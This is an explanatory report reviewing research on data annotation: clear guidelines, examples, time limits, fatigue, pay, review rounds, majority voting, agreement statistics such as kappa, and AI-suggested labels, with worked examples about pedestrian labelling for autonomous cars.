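The version with pictures also had more than twice as many words as the longer text and covered additional rare cases, so the pictures can't explain all of the improvement. They probably explain most of it, since lengthening the text from 168 words to 446 had not helped. The experiment covered only one kind of image and did not test whether an ordinary quality check would have caught the same errors. The labelling company understand.ai supplied annotations, paid for part of the work and employed Rädsch. Such a company benefits if clients accept that their own instructions cause errors, although this doesn't explain why text alone failed to help.

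The result is encouraging for clients with short deadlines, because annotators can take in a picture of a partly hidden instrument faster than a paragraph about one. Someone who joins a project halfway through can also use the picture without a colleague's help.

### Examples that annotators copy too closely

Examples can also narrow what people produce. In *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022), Parmar, Mishra and colleagues examined the instructions for 14 sets of test questions for language models. Online workers had written the questions after reading an average of about eight examples. In a typical set, 73 percent of the examples shared one pattern of words, and so did about 61 percent of the questions the workers wrote.

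For one part of a test about time, the instructions gave three example questions, all asking "how long" something took. Workers used the same words in 88 percent of the questions they wrote for it, although they could have asked about duration in many other ways. When the researchers collected questions for two of the tests without showing examples, the usual patterns were much rarer. This is good evidence that workers were copying the examples and not just choosing the most natural wording.

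The copying affected the models too. When Parmar and colleagues trained a small model only on questions that followed the pattern, it averaged 55.9 on similar questions and 42.2 on the rest. A larger model had a smaller gap, averaging 54.5 and 50. Both models were tiny by current standards, so the effect on a new model may be weaker.

These workers were writing questions. Pictures in a manual could have a similar effect on annotators who choose between labels such as "van" and "truck", even though they have no wording to copy. If every example of a pedestrian shows an adult walking in daylight, annotators may look less carefully for a child sitting on a kerb at night. Parmar and colleagues suggest showing each worker a different random sample from a growing collection of examples. That should work well for writing questions, but it could lower agreement on labels, because two annotators would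 have learned the same class from different pictures.

### Finding the gaps before production

He and colleagues tested a faster way to find unclear rules. They had six AI models label 6,595 remarks from tutoring sessions using the first version of the tutoring codebook, which the experts later spent six months improving. If the models disagreed strongly about a remark, the codebook might be ambiguous or missing a rule.

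The researchers measured disagreement as D = −Σ p log₂ p ÷ log₂ n, where n is the number of models and p is the share of them that chose a given label. D is 0 when all the models agree and 1 when each chooses a different label. With six models, a split of five to one gives 0.25, an even split between two labels gives 0.39, and an even split among three gives 0.61. The experts could then concentrate on the remarks with the highest D.

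He and colleagues tried three ways of using the experts' time. In the first, an AI model rewrote the rules and the experts corrected its draft. In the second, the experts answered questions the model generated about the unclear points. In the third, they labelled the disputed remarks and explained why, and the model turned their explanations into rules. The third method worked best. AI models using the resulting codebook matched the experts' labels 64.9 percent of the time, compared with 60.5 percent for the best version of the question method and 57.8 percent for the codebook that had taken six months.

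The experts needed only a few hours for this, but their judgement was essential. Two automatic methods for revising the codebook without them produced versions that did worse than the original. The experiment tested the new rules only on AI models. Human annotators might benefit less from a codebook that an AI model wrote for other models, particularly a long one.

*Thomson* (2026) recommends a step that takes even less effort: checking a draft against a list of common weaknesses before any annotator sees it. According to the paper, this closes most of the gaps before experts spend time on a trial round, but that judgement is based on practice and not on a controlled comparison. Human annotators can also point out the problems. He and colleagues mention three earlier tools for online work. Sprout collects workers' questions to find gaps in a task description, WingIt passes unclear points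 back to the client, and Revolt uses disagreements between workers to sharpen the definitions of classes.

Disagreement reveals only the cases that people or models interpret differently. It would probably not have exposed the problem with the roadside grass, because the guidelines did not yet require annotators to separate grass from gravel. To catch the problem before production, the client would have had to look at a few finished images and notice that something it wanted was missing.

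## Do labels get worse when annotators work faster?

Even annotators who know the rules need time to look at each item. Shortening the time limit does more harm when they already have little time. Cutting it from 100 seconds to 70 may barely affect the labels, while cutting it from 40 to 10 may make the whole batch unusable. Experiments on short tasks support this, but none lasted a whole shift.

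### The speed-accuracy curve

Accuracy tends to rise steeply in the first moments of looking and then flatten out, a pattern known as the speed-accuracy trade-off. Suppose an annotator must decide whether a cluttered street scene contains a pedestrian, however small. The annotator would be right 50 percent of the time by guessing and 98 percent of the time with no time limit. If every ten seconds of looking halves the gap to 98 percent, accuracy after t seconds is 98 − 48 × 2^(−t/10) percent.

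| Time per photograph | Accuracy | Wrong labels per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 98.0% | 20 |
| 70 seconds | 97.6% | 24 |
| 40 seconds | 95.0% | 50 |
| 10 seconds | 74.0% | 260 |

These numbers are invented, but they show why a firm that keeps raising its target can be surprised by a sharp rise in errors. The first cut of 30 seconds adds about three wrong labels per 1,000, which no reviewer would notice. The second adds 26 and the third adds 210, so a manager who saw no harm from the first cut would have little basis for predicting the effect of the third.

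How accuracy changes with time spent also varies by item. An annotator can label an empty road correctly in a second, but may still be finding people in a crowded crossing after a minute.

Drawing boxes depends on the hand as well as the eye. An annotator who has 71 seconds to box 16 people and vehicles, and needs six seconds for each, will leave five without a box. To finish all 16, the annotator has to draw faster, and the boxes will probably fit less tightly.

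### Pictures that vanish

Lim, Larson and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*, paid 30 people to name the breed of dog in 250 photographs. At sign-up, the researchers randomly assigned them to three groups of ten, which would see each photograph for 0.1, 1 or 2.5 seconds. Everyone first studied examples and passed an untimed test. In the main task, after each photograph vanished, they could take as long as they liked to choose one of ten breeds.

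| Viewing time | Accuracy on all photographs | Accuracy where the dog was small |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 88.3% | 68.8% |
| 1 second | 97.8% | 95.0% |
| 2.5 seconds | 96.0% | 88.1% |

Scores rose by more than nine points with the extra 0.9 seconds between the first two groups, but didn't improve with the next 1.5 seconds. The slight drop at 2.5 seconds may be due to chance or boredom. The answer buttons didn't work until the photograph disappeared, and four of the ten people in that group complained about the wait.

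The shortest limit lowered accuracy mostly on certain kinds of photographs. Accuracy on small dogs was 26 points lower at 0.1 seconds than at one second, although only 16 photographs showed them. A majority vote among three people from the fastest group could fix many of the errors. The labels that passed the vote were 99.6 percent correct, but on average 89 of the 250 photographs did not pass and still needed a label.

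Lim and colleagues also conclude that workers prefer shorter time limits. This is doubtful, because they report a test statistic of 737, and the largest possible value for 30 independent scores is 29. In the written comments, 13 of the 30 participants said the photographs disappeared too soon.

In *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing* (2016), Krishna and colleagues had workers watch a rapid stream of images and press a key whenever they saw what they were looking for. Nobody can react within a tenth of a second, so each key press came a few images late. The researchers showed the images to several people in different random orders, then used the typical delay to work out which image had probably caused each key press.

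The work went about ten times faster overall when workers spent 0.1 seconds on each image instead of 1.7. Precision, the share of flagged images that really contained the target, stayed at 0.97. Recall, the share of images with the target that workers flagged, fell from 0.96 to 0.81, so workers would miss 190 of every 1,000 images containing a dog instead of 40. The faster method works very well for a client who wants 800 pictures of dogs from a huge collection, but very badly for one who needs to find every pedestrian. It also worked poorly when workers had to notice that something was absent, with recall of only 0.31.

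The gain in speed depended on letting people make mistakes. Krishna and colleagues argue that punishing every error makes workers slow and deliberate. In an outsourcing centre, each correction lowers an annotator's accuracy rate, so nobody could safely accept more mistakes in order to work faster unless the firm also changed how it counts errors.

### Reading against the clock

The results are similar for reading tasks, which take longer than recognising a dog. In *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues asked online workers in the United States and India to rate how relevant news articles were to a search topic. They then measured how closely these ratings agreed with earlier ones from trained judges, correcting for chance agreement.

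With no time limit, half the workers took 13 seconds or less per article, though a few took over nine minutes. Ratings that took about 5 to 25 seconds agreed best with the trained judges. The researchers then tested time limits with groups of three workers. Agreement rose as the limit increased to about 30 seconds, then levelled off.

They also tested how best to divide 150 seconds of work on each article, from 25 people with six seconds each to three people with 50. Five or six people with 25 to 30 seconds each gave the best results. Among American workers, agreement was 0.54 with 25 people at six seconds, 0.61 with five at 30 seconds and 0.48 with three at 50 seconds. The figures in between don't rise and fall smoothly, so the exact peak is uncertain.

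These workers had to look at the article for the full time before they could answer. When workers could answer early, the Americans' agreement was 0.47 with a 30-second limit, no better than the 0.50 they reached with no limit. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from stopping people from answering too soon, which an AET doesn't do because it sets a maximum time but no minimum.

*The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior* (Rahbariasl, 2018) describes a similar test in a laboratory at the University of Waterloo. Forty-eight people, nearly all students, judged 120 news articles as relevant or irrelevant, with 15, 30 or 60 seconds per article. Their accuracy was 70, 70 and 72 percent, respectively, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

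One reason is that annotators rarely needed the longer limits. With a 60-second limit, they used 17 seconds on average and ran over on 2 percent of the articles. With a 15-second limit, they used nine seconds on average and ran over on 18 percent.

Participants made a different mix of mistakes when they had less time. They wrongly accepted 23 percent of the irrelevant articles with 60 seconds and 30 percent with 15 seconds. They also found 64 percent of the relevant articles with 60 seconds and 68 percent with 15, although that difference could be chance. Half of the articles were relevant, so the two changes nearly cancelled out in the overall accuracy.

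In most real searches, relevant documents are rare. If only 100 documents in 10,000 are relevant, then at the same rates, people given 15 seconds would accept about 690 more irrelevant documents and find four more relevant ones. A client who checked only accuracy in a trial with equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant documents would miss this problem.

People worked faster when they had less to read, with no clear change in accuracy. When Rahbariasl showed participants one well-chosen paragraph instead of the whole article, their average time fell from 14.9 to 10.6 seconds. Accuracy was 72 percent with the paragraph and 70 percent with the full text.

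More time doesn't always help people who feel rushed. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), online workers had 60 seconds to read a text before answering a difficult question about it. Some versions of the task also included extracts and arguments, and several workers said they couldn't read the arguments in time. Raising the limit to 90 seconds barely improved accuracy, and raising it to 120 seconds helped mainly the people who had no extracts or arguments to read.

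This could mean that 60 seconds was enough, or that 90 was still far too little. When a task takes several steps, a little extra time can make no difference to raters who have far too little, just as it makes none to those who already have enough. A rater who needs two minutes to find a reliable page about a drug dose gains nothing from 90 seconds instead of 60. The American raters who complained that their AETs were too short may well be right, even if a slightly longer limit would not improve their ratings.

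### Tiredness, pay and hard items

On a real project, it is hard to tell whether a mistake came from the hourly target, fatigue or difficult items. The junior team lead at Data Futures expected annotators who had fallen behind in the morning to rush and make mistakes after lunch. But by then they would also be tired, and they may have fallen behind because their items were harder. The experiments on time limits avoid this problem by giving comparable items to people with different limits.

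Tiredness can make labels worse even when nobody is timing each item. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, had five annotators look for unstated steps in the arguments of 1,482 tweets and write them out. In one example, a person refuses a Covid vaccine because they want to have children, which assumes that the vaccine causes infertility. The annotators completed about 7.5 tweets an hour.

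Most of the annotators found more than two hours of annotation a day "excruciating", and they consistently said that their capacity and the quality of their work dropped sharply after that point. At two hours a day, one person would need 99 working days to finish the tweets. The project lasted four months, and several annotators couldn't complete their share.

This is good evidence that demanding work tires people quickly, but Pastor and Oostdijk did not compare error rates by the hour. Drawing boxes takes less thought, so annotators may be able to do it for longer before their work suffers. Checking facts or writing marking criteria for chatbots is much more like the work in the tweet project, and an eight-hour day would be four times as long as those annotators could comfortably manage.

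There is little other evidence on fatigue. Lim and colleagues saw no general decline in accuracy during their experiment, but the whole session took less than 45 minutes. Mortágua (2025), in *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, tested a system that assigns work according to annotators' mood and tiredness, but used simulated annotators and assumed a loss from fatigue of 2 or 4 percent.

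Getting faster with practice doesn't necessarily make labels worse. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three annotators labelled the sentiment of tweets without a time limit. Their median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds in training to under nine seconds by the sixth batch. They spent about as long on tweets they all agreed on as on those where all three disagreed. The researchers concluded that speed and quality changed independently.

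However, as the project went on, each of the three annotators gave the same label to longer and longer runs of tweets. For two of them, this was clearest from the fifth batch onwards. Similar tweets may have been grouped by chance, or the annotators may have slipped into repeating the same label. If they all slipped towards the most common label, their agreement could stay high while the labels got worse.

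Pay per item gives people another reason to hurry. James (2026) warns in *Counting on Consensus*, a review of ways to measure agreement, that flat rates reward speed over accuracy and leave slower or more careful annotators with very low hourly pay. At 25 cents a photograph, someone who takes 60 seconds on each earns $15 an hour. Spending another 30 seconds on checking cuts that to $10, while rushing to finish in 40 seconds raises it to $22.50. If the client rejects a tenth of the rushed work without paying for it, the annotator still earns $20.25 an hour.

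James bases the warning about flat pay on earlier research and did not run an experiment, so it includes no estimate of how many errors flat pay causes. The incentive to rush would be weaker if people also lost access to future work when their work was rejected. Flat rates can also lead clients to overpay or underpay. Lim and colleagues cite a client that set its rate from a trial run and paid 168 percent more than it would have paid based on workers' actual average time. In another case, pay came out 16 percent below the intended hourly minimum.

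### Why time spent is a poor sign of care

Slow answers can be less accurate than fast ones. Lim and colleagues studied an older collection of more than 500,000 labels from 2,571 people, who had sorted small pictures into classes such as "frog" and "truck" without a time limit. Of the people whose times they could plot, 2,425 had spent longer on the pictures they got wrong, and 118 had spent longer on the ones they got right.

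The likely explanation is that hard pictures both slow people down and lead to mistakes. Someone who recognises a frog at once answers quickly and correctly, while someone who stares at a brown blur for ten seconds may still choose the wrong animal. Spending only one second on the blur would save nine seconds and probably make the label no worse, but rushing would be a mistake on items that people label more accurately after a second look.

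*Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (2015) describes a task in which workers judged whether a web address was relevant to a name. They could match an address ending in "Switzerland" to the country at a glance, but they had to look up an address ending in a code to tell whether it belonged to "Southern Avenue". Slower workers gave better answers on some items and worse answers on others, and on others time made no difference. Overall, accuracy was lowest among the very fastest and the very slowest answers.

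Fast work may also be a sign of skill. For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), annotators rated 60 pairs of stories on six qualities, with each pair totaling about 1,000 words. The annotators' median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds a pair. The researchers considered discarding one very fast annotator's work, but kept it because this person was a professional reader who had studied English at degree level and worked at a steady pace throughout.

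That was a reasonable decision, but a steady pace is weak evidence of careful reading, since a person can skim steadily. Finishing 1,000 words in 108 seconds means reading more than 550 words a minute, without counting the time needed for the ratings. Checking a sample of the ratings would have been a better test than timing the work.

An extremely short time can still be a useful warning, since nobody can read a 500-word answer in two seconds. Flagging slow raters is much harder to defend, because it will catch people who happened to get difficult items. Google's raters reported being flagged for taking their time, while reviewers on OpenAI projects treat a very fast finish as a possible sign of cheating.

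### What wrong labels do to a model

Whether errors matter depends on their pattern as well as their number. If annotators click the wrong button at random on 10 percent of photographs, about nine out of ten pictures of any particular kind of pedestrian still have the right label, so a model can learn the correct answer from enough examples. In a simple mathematical model with two classes, where each label flips with probability e, the number of examples needed grows by a factor of about 1 ÷ (1 − 2e)². An error rate of 10 percent therefore requires about 56 percent more data than correct labels would, and a rate of 25 percent requires four times as much.

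More data doesn't help if the errors are systematic. If hurried annotators overlook most children sitting on the kerb, the model will learn that such children are not pedestrians, and another 50,000 photographs labelled at the same pace would reinforce the mistake.

The experiments suggest that many errors people make in a hurry are systematic. Lim and colleagues' fastest group did worst on small dogs, and the workers watching Krishna's rapid stream missed targets far more often than they raised false alarms. Rahbariasl's participants became more willing to call an article relevant. James warns that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgements and may raise agreement for the wrong reasons.

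Errors in a test set, the labelled data that engineers use to measure a finished model, can lead a client to choose the wrong model. Suppose engineers test two models on 1,000 photographs, and 50 of the labels are wrong. Model A finds small, distant pedestrians, while Model B misses them because it learned from hurried labels.

| | True accuracy | Score if the 50 errors are random | Score if annotators missed 50 small pedestrians |
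|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 97% | 92.3% | 92% |
| Model B | 94% | 89.6% | 99% |

Random errors lower both models' scores but leave the better model ahead. When the annotators miss the pedestrians, model A loses 50 marks for detecting them, and model B gains 50 for missing them too. The client would put the worse model into its cars and believe it was almost perfect. A firm short of time should therefore protect the test set first, especially since it is usually much smaller than the training set.

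Some labels that look wrong are only different readings of an ambiguous item. In early experiments by Pastor and Oostdijk, models trained on the full distribution of annotators' answers did better than those trained only on the majority answer, especially on the tweets that annotators disagreed about most. A client who treats every minority answer as a mistake caused by rushing may be discarding useful information.

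### From a short task to a full shift

Rahbariasl's participants spent about 25 minutes judging articles, and Maddalena's workers judged eight articles at a time. An annotator who has 101 seconds for each street photograph labels 250 of them in a seven-hour day and does the same the next day. A time limit that is harmless in a short session could therefore seriously reduce label quality late in a shift. Lim and colleagues also admitted only people who had passed a test, whereas some outsourcing firms put newcomers on a project with hardly any preparation.

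Other differences could mean that the experiments overstate how much speed harms labels in a centre. Salaried annotators have months to practise, and they can spend longer on a difficult photograph by hurrying through easy ones. In the experiments, time saved on one item could not be spent on another, so the limits were more like a rater's timer than an hourly target.

The largest gap is that all of these time-limit experiments had people choose an answer rather than draw. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that their method would not work for tracing objects, because the image can't disappear while someone is still drawing on it. Most annotators in the Indian studies mainly drew boxes and outlines, so nobody can tell from these experiments how many seconds a firm could safely cut from that work.

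## How do outsourcing firms keep labels consistent, and what do they give up for it?

The client is paying the outsourcing firm to label 50,000 new photographs, so the firm has no existing labels to check its work against. It can have someone review each label, mix in photographs with known answers, or put the same question to several annotators. Nearly all of these methods take time away from labelling new photographs. In the ten-day example, labelling every photograph once takes 1,400 hours.

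| Method | Assumption | Change in hours |
|---|---|---|
| Full review | One checker for every four or five annotators | 280 to 350 more |
| Sampling by a senior checker | One photograph in ten | 28 to 35 more |
| Final check by the project manager | One photograph in a hundred | About 3 more |
| Script for missing labels | A programmer writes it once | A few more |
| Test items with known answers | One for every 20 real photographs | 70 more |
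| Three annotators per photograph | Each takes the full 101 seconds | 2,800 more |
| AI-suggested labels | They save 23 percent of labelling time | About 320 fewer |

The ratio of checkers to annotators comes from Wang and colleagues, and the 23 percent figure comes from an experiment on labelling video. The other rates are invented.

### Three rounds of review

In the Indian firms, a batch goes through full review, sampling and a final check before delivery. At the firm where annotators had to label 65 images a day, checkers had a target of 250. A checker who met it covered the work of just under four annotators and had about 100 seconds per image in a seven-hour day.

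Wang and colleagues report that accuracy was usually around 98 percent after these three rounds. Three annotators said their companies pushed for no errors at all. Review could plausibly raise accuracy to 98 percent, for example if annotators get 90 percent of labels right and checkers correct four out of five mistakes without adding any.

How good an accuracy rate is depends on whether the firm counts boxes or whole images. In a street scene with 16 boxes, each with a 98 percent chance of being right, the chance that all 16 are right is only 72 percent. A firm could truthfully report 98 percent accuracy for boxes while more than a quarter of its images contained a mistake. Wang and colleagues do not say which the firms counted.

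A small sample can also make a poor batch look good. Suppose a senior checker looks at 100 labels from a batch in which 5 percent are wrong. About one time in eight, the sample will contain two errors or fewer, and the batch will seem to have reached 98 percent accuracy. With 1,000 labels this would almost never happen, but the check would take ten times as long.

### What does 98 percent measure?

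The accuracy rate misses any mistake that the annotator and the checker share, such as the box round the man on the bus-shelter poster. If 3 percent of the boxes in a batch surround people on posters, and the checkers approve them all, a batch with a reported rate of 98 percent is only 95 percent right for a client who wants real pedestrians. Another round of review under the same guidelines would not help. The checkers are unlikely to know much more than the annotators about what the client wants. In the Indian firms, annotators typically became checkers after six months, though one did after three.

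Measuring how much review improves labels requires a reference that doesn't come from the firm's own checkers. In *Quality Assured*, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2024) had one for the surgical images from their 2022 experiment. They obtained the outlines that four annotation companies drew, both before and after the companies' 34 checkers corrected them. The job went through a software company's normal stream of projects, so the annotation companies probably did not know they were being studied.

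Review made little or no difference to the quality of the outlines. When annotators and checkers had only the short text instructions, review barely changed how closely the median outline matched the reference. With longer or illustrated instructions, it had no effect on the match at two companies and improved it by less than 2 percent at the other two. The checkers fixed a few severe errors, such as a missed instrument, but left the vast majority. Unreviewed work from annotators with illustrated instructions was far better than reviewed work from annotators with the short text.

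If a checker repairs the worst 5 percent of images, the median may not change. The count of severe errors would reflect those repairs, but it also showed little benefit. A more serious limitation is that the researchers answered no questions about the instructions. In an ordinary project, a checker may have learned the client's preferences from earlier rejections, and could then catch mistakes that annotators don't recognise. The experiment also covered only tracing, and a wrong class may be easier to spot than a slightly wrong outline.

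Review was more likely to improve images with dark, overlapping or partly hidden instruments. Rädsch and colleagues therefore suggest training software to find difficult images for review. If a fifth of the street photographs were dark or crowded, reviewing only those would take 56 to 70 hours instead of 280 to 350. Difficult photographs may take longer to check, but the saving would still be large.

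### Who pays for checking?

Clients benefit from review but do not always pay for it. On the project for cashierless shops, the centre paid for its own checkers, who reviewed every submitted task and measured accuracy at 99.5 percent. Balaji, a manager there, told Chandhiramowuli and colleagues that the client was "not that focussed on quality" at the time. He had presented the results at a quarterly meeting and offered a dedicated checking team with its own reports if the client would fund it, but the client had not yet answered.

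The centre chose the checkers, ran the audit and used the result in a sales pitch, so the 99.5 percent accuracy figure needs outside confirmation. The figure is also a weak sales argument, because a client that already gets that accuracy without paying for checkers has little reason to start.

Under a volume contract, the firm has to pay for checking out of the price per item. One checker for every five annotators adds 20 percent to the hours worked, while a Chinese manager put margins in routine labelling at 3 to 5 percent. A firm that forgot to include checking in its price would lose money.

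The contract may also explain why firms rely on review when better instructions could do more to keep labels consistent. Only the client can settle many of the unclear rules, and its engineers would have to spend time on an illustrated manual. The client would get better labels, but under a volume contract the firm would keep any savings from reduced checking unless the price fell.

### Scripts and hidden tests

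A script that finds missing boxes and empty fields adds almost no time per photograph, but it can't check whether "van" is the right class.

A technical lead at an American client company, interviewed by Wang and colleagues, hid items with known answers among the ordinary tasks to measure average performance and find annotators who "might be struggling". Annotation firms also held periodic exams on speed and accuracy to decide who needed more training.

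One day's tests are too few to measure an annotator's accuracy reliably. An annotator who labels 250 photographs a day, with one test for every 20, will see about 12 tests. Someone who is right 95 percent of the time will fail two or more of them, and so score 83 percent or less, about one day in eight. A manager who reacts to each day's score will therefore regularly reprimand reliable people. After 20 days and 240 tests, the annotator's score will usually be within three percentage points of their true accuracy.

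Test items also need reliable answers, usually from an expert. For their paper on annotation as measurement, Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. Some said that an expert's labels must cover the same range of cases as the real data, or the tests will miss whole types of mistakes. Experts are surest about easy items, so a test set can end up with too few difficult ones. And if the expert follows a faulty rule, an annotator who is right to break it, for example by ignoring the man on the poster, will fail the test.

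### Three votes or one careful annotator

A firm or platform can also give the same item to several annotators and keep the majority answer. Suppose three fast annotators independently decide whether a photograph contains a pedestrian, and each is right 80 percent of the time. The probability that all three are right is 0.8³ = 0.512, and the probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6 percent of the time.

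One slower annotator might do just as well. Suppose this person spends 50 percent longer on each photograph and is right 90 percent of the time.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Labour per photograph |
|---|---|---|
| One fast annotator | 80% | 1 |
| One slower annotator | 90% | 1.5 |
| Two fast annotators, and a third if they disagree | 89.6% | 2.3 |
| Three fast annotators | 89.6% | 3 |
| Three slower annotators | 97.2% | 4.5 |
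| Five fast annotators | 94.2% | 5 |

On these assumptions, one slower annotator is slightly more accurate than a majority vote of three fast ones, and takes half the labour. Bringing in the third annotator only when the first two disagree cuts the cost of the vote by almost a quarter, but it still costs more than having one annotator work slowly. A client who can afford five fast annotators would get better labels from three careful ones.

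Slowing down works only if the extra time improves accuracy, and in the time-limit experiments the benefit levelled off. Voting also lets a checker know which labels to review. The three fast annotators would all agree on 52 percent of the photographs, and 98.5 percent of those labels would be right. They would split two to one on the other 48 percent, and the majority would be right only 80 percent of the time. One slower annotator would leave about 5,000 wrong labels among the 50,000 photographs, and a checker would have no way to tell from the labels which ones were wrong.

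Platforms need repeated votes more than centres do, because some of their workers submit nonsense. In *Quality Assured*, Rädsch and colleagues classed about 20 percent of the annotated images from Mechanical Turk as spam, and none of those from the four companies. The companies also charged a median of 61 percent less for the same images, even though they paid checkers.

Majority voting relies on annotators making mistakes independently, but an ambiguous rule can mislead them all in the same way. If all three annotators think "person" includes people on posters, they will agree on the wrong label, and no one will send it for review.

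More votes can even increase errors. *Minority Reports* includes a proof that adding votes reduces errors only if each annotator is more likely to be right than wrong about the item. Suppose a client wants a blouse reflected in a mirror to be labelled, but 70 percent of annotators told to "label all clothing" would ignore it. The chance of a wrong answer is 70 percent with one annotator, 78 percent with a majority vote of three, and 92 percent with a majority vote of 11. The client could pay for 11 answers and become more confident in the wrong one, when a sentence about reflections in the guidelines would have prevented the mistake.

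### Why 90 percent agreement can mean almost nothing

Raw agreement also includes matches that happen by chance. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for these when two annotators label the same items. James gives the formula as κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ), where Pₒ is the share of items on which the two agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each annotator uses each class. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less.

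Suppose two annotators sort 200 photographs into "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian" and agree on 180. If both choose each label half the time, Pₑ is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. If instead both choose "no pedestrian" 95 percent of the time, Pₑ is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and kappa is (0.9 − 0.905) ÷ 0.095, or about −0.05.

The second result is poor because the two annotators did not agree on a single pedestrian. Each marked a pedestrian in ten of the 200 photographs, and they disagreed on 20, so they must have marked different photographs. Their 90 percent agreement comes entirely from the 180 photographs in which neither marked a pedestrian. A client who wants a car to brake for people should be alarmed by these labels.

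Kappa can be very low even when agreement is high, which statisticians call a paradox. James describes an alternative, Gwet's AC1, that is more stable when one class is much more common than the other. For these 200 photographs, AC1 would be about 0.89. A firm could therefore report 90 percent raw agreement, an AC1 of 0.89 or a kappa of −0.05, all calculated correctly from the same labels. The client would learn more by also asking how often the annotators agreed on the rare class.

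Annotators who all wrongly box the man on the poster can still reach a kappa of 1, which means perfect agreement. Several researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed knew that high agreement doesn't make labels correct, but most still calculated agreement and tried to raise it because they felt others would not accept their labels without a high score.

### Who disagrees, and when

*Minority Reports* examines disagreement on a professional annotation platform, using more than a million answers from 94 annotators. The annotators looked at small sections of European street scenes and answered six questions about each, such as whether it showed a human being, a reflection or a figure on a poster. Each question went to five to 12 people. An answer took 0.9 seconds on average, and 4.2 percent of answers differed from the majority or said "can't solve". In a second study, which asked 18 annotators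 only whether the object was a pedestrian, that share was 5.2 percent.

When the researchers tried to predict which answers in the larger study would differ from the majority, knowing which picture was being labeled improved the predictions about twice as much as knowing who labeled it. A manager who sees only each person's disagreement rate can therefore mistake a run of difficult pictures for poor work.

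How long someone had been working mattered much less. In the larger study, annotators disagreed with the majority less often as a session went on, then more often again. By the published coefficients, the risk of disagreement was lowest after about an hour and a half and returned to its starting level after a little over three hours, which fits a warm-up period followed by fatigue. But half of the sessions in the later part of the study lasted 41 minutes or less, so the evidence for long sessions comes from few people. In the smaller study, the pattern disappeared once the model accounted for differences between annotators and pictures.

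Most of the repeated answers were not needed to find the majority. The researchers simulated a system that cancelled an assignment if it predicted that the annotator would disagree with the majority. The system recorded every answer for the first 36 hours, then updated its predictions every hour. It cancelled assignments only for questions that had at least three answers, and only if fewer than a fifth of those answers disagreed. It dropped 35 percent of the answers and kept more than 99.9 percent of the majority labels, which would have saved about 92 hours of work. Dropping answers at random preserved fewer of the labels at every level of saving. With daily instead of hourly updates, the system could drop only about 13 percent of the answers.

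Some annotators would have lost much more work than others. Of the 87 people active in the simulation, nine lost more than half of their assignments, while 19 lost none. If a platform pays per answer, the client's saving comes out of some people's earnings much more than others'.

The 99.9 percent figure measures how well the system reproduced the majority's answers, which may have been wrong. The system removes annotators who are predicted to disagree with the majority, so it may remove one who reliably notices that a "pedestrian" is on a poster. The paper acknowledges that answers outside the majority can contain useful information. The method is a sensible way to save money on questions that most people answer correctly, but it is risky if the client doesn't yet know whether its rules are clear.

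### Correcting an AI system's labels

AI-suggested labels are the only method in the opening table that can save time. An AI system labels the items first, and annotators accept or correct its suggestions. In a small test reported in *AnnoABSA* (2026), suggestions cut the time to label the opinions in a piece of text by 30 percent, from 34.8 to 24.2 seconds. The paper also cites time savings of 36 percent for X-ray images and 73 percent for the propaganda tweets studied by Sahitaj and colleagues.

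Annotators in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) were no faster with suggestions from a language model than without them. They had to rate the quality of each suggestion, which may have used up the time saved. The tasks were also subjective, and reading a doubtful suggestion before deciding can take as long as deciding alone.

The 23 percent in the opening table comes from *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 2025). Eighteen people marked when events began and ended in surveillance-style videos and whether each was normal. Each person labelled five videos with suggestions and five without, and the average time fell from 190 to 146 seconds.

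The annotators also agreed more with each other when they had suggestions from the system. They may have stopped marking the same event a few seconds apart, or they may have adopted the system's view of what was abnormal. The variety of labels hardly changed, so Gutiérrez and colleagues think the suggestions mostly helped with timing. With so few annotators, they could not rule out a subtler influence on the labels.

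Whether people notice a bad suggestion depends heavily on the kind of mistake. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and made four of the last seven wrong. Workers who accepted all seven would have been right 43 percent of the time, but on average they were right about 67 percent of the time.

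| Mistake in the suggestion | Share of workers who caught it |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| Right number from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| Number that broke a rule in the instructions | 31% |

The rules were at the bottom of every screen, so workers did not have to remember them. The workers were good at comparing a suggestion with the table, but poor at judging whether the number was the kind the rules asked for. In street photographs, annotators would probably notice a box that misses a pedestrian's legs, but might well accept a neat box around a man on a poster. If annotators caught only 31 percent of 1,000 suggestions that broke a written rule, 690 would remain. Trained annotators who use the same rules every day should do better than online workers who are new to them.

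Workers who had to type in the right number corrected fewer wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag an error, but they also changed fewer suggestions that were already right. As a result they were no less accurate, at 68 percent compared with 66 percent. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no clear difference. Neither did showing three wrong suggestions at the start, which the researchers had expected to make people more suspicious.

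People who were sceptical of AI caught more mistakes than those who liked it, but they also rejected more correct suggestions. Beck and colleagues measured these attitudes in a survey a week earlier and could not assign them at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain the result. It would be premature for a firm to hire checkers based on their attitude to AI.

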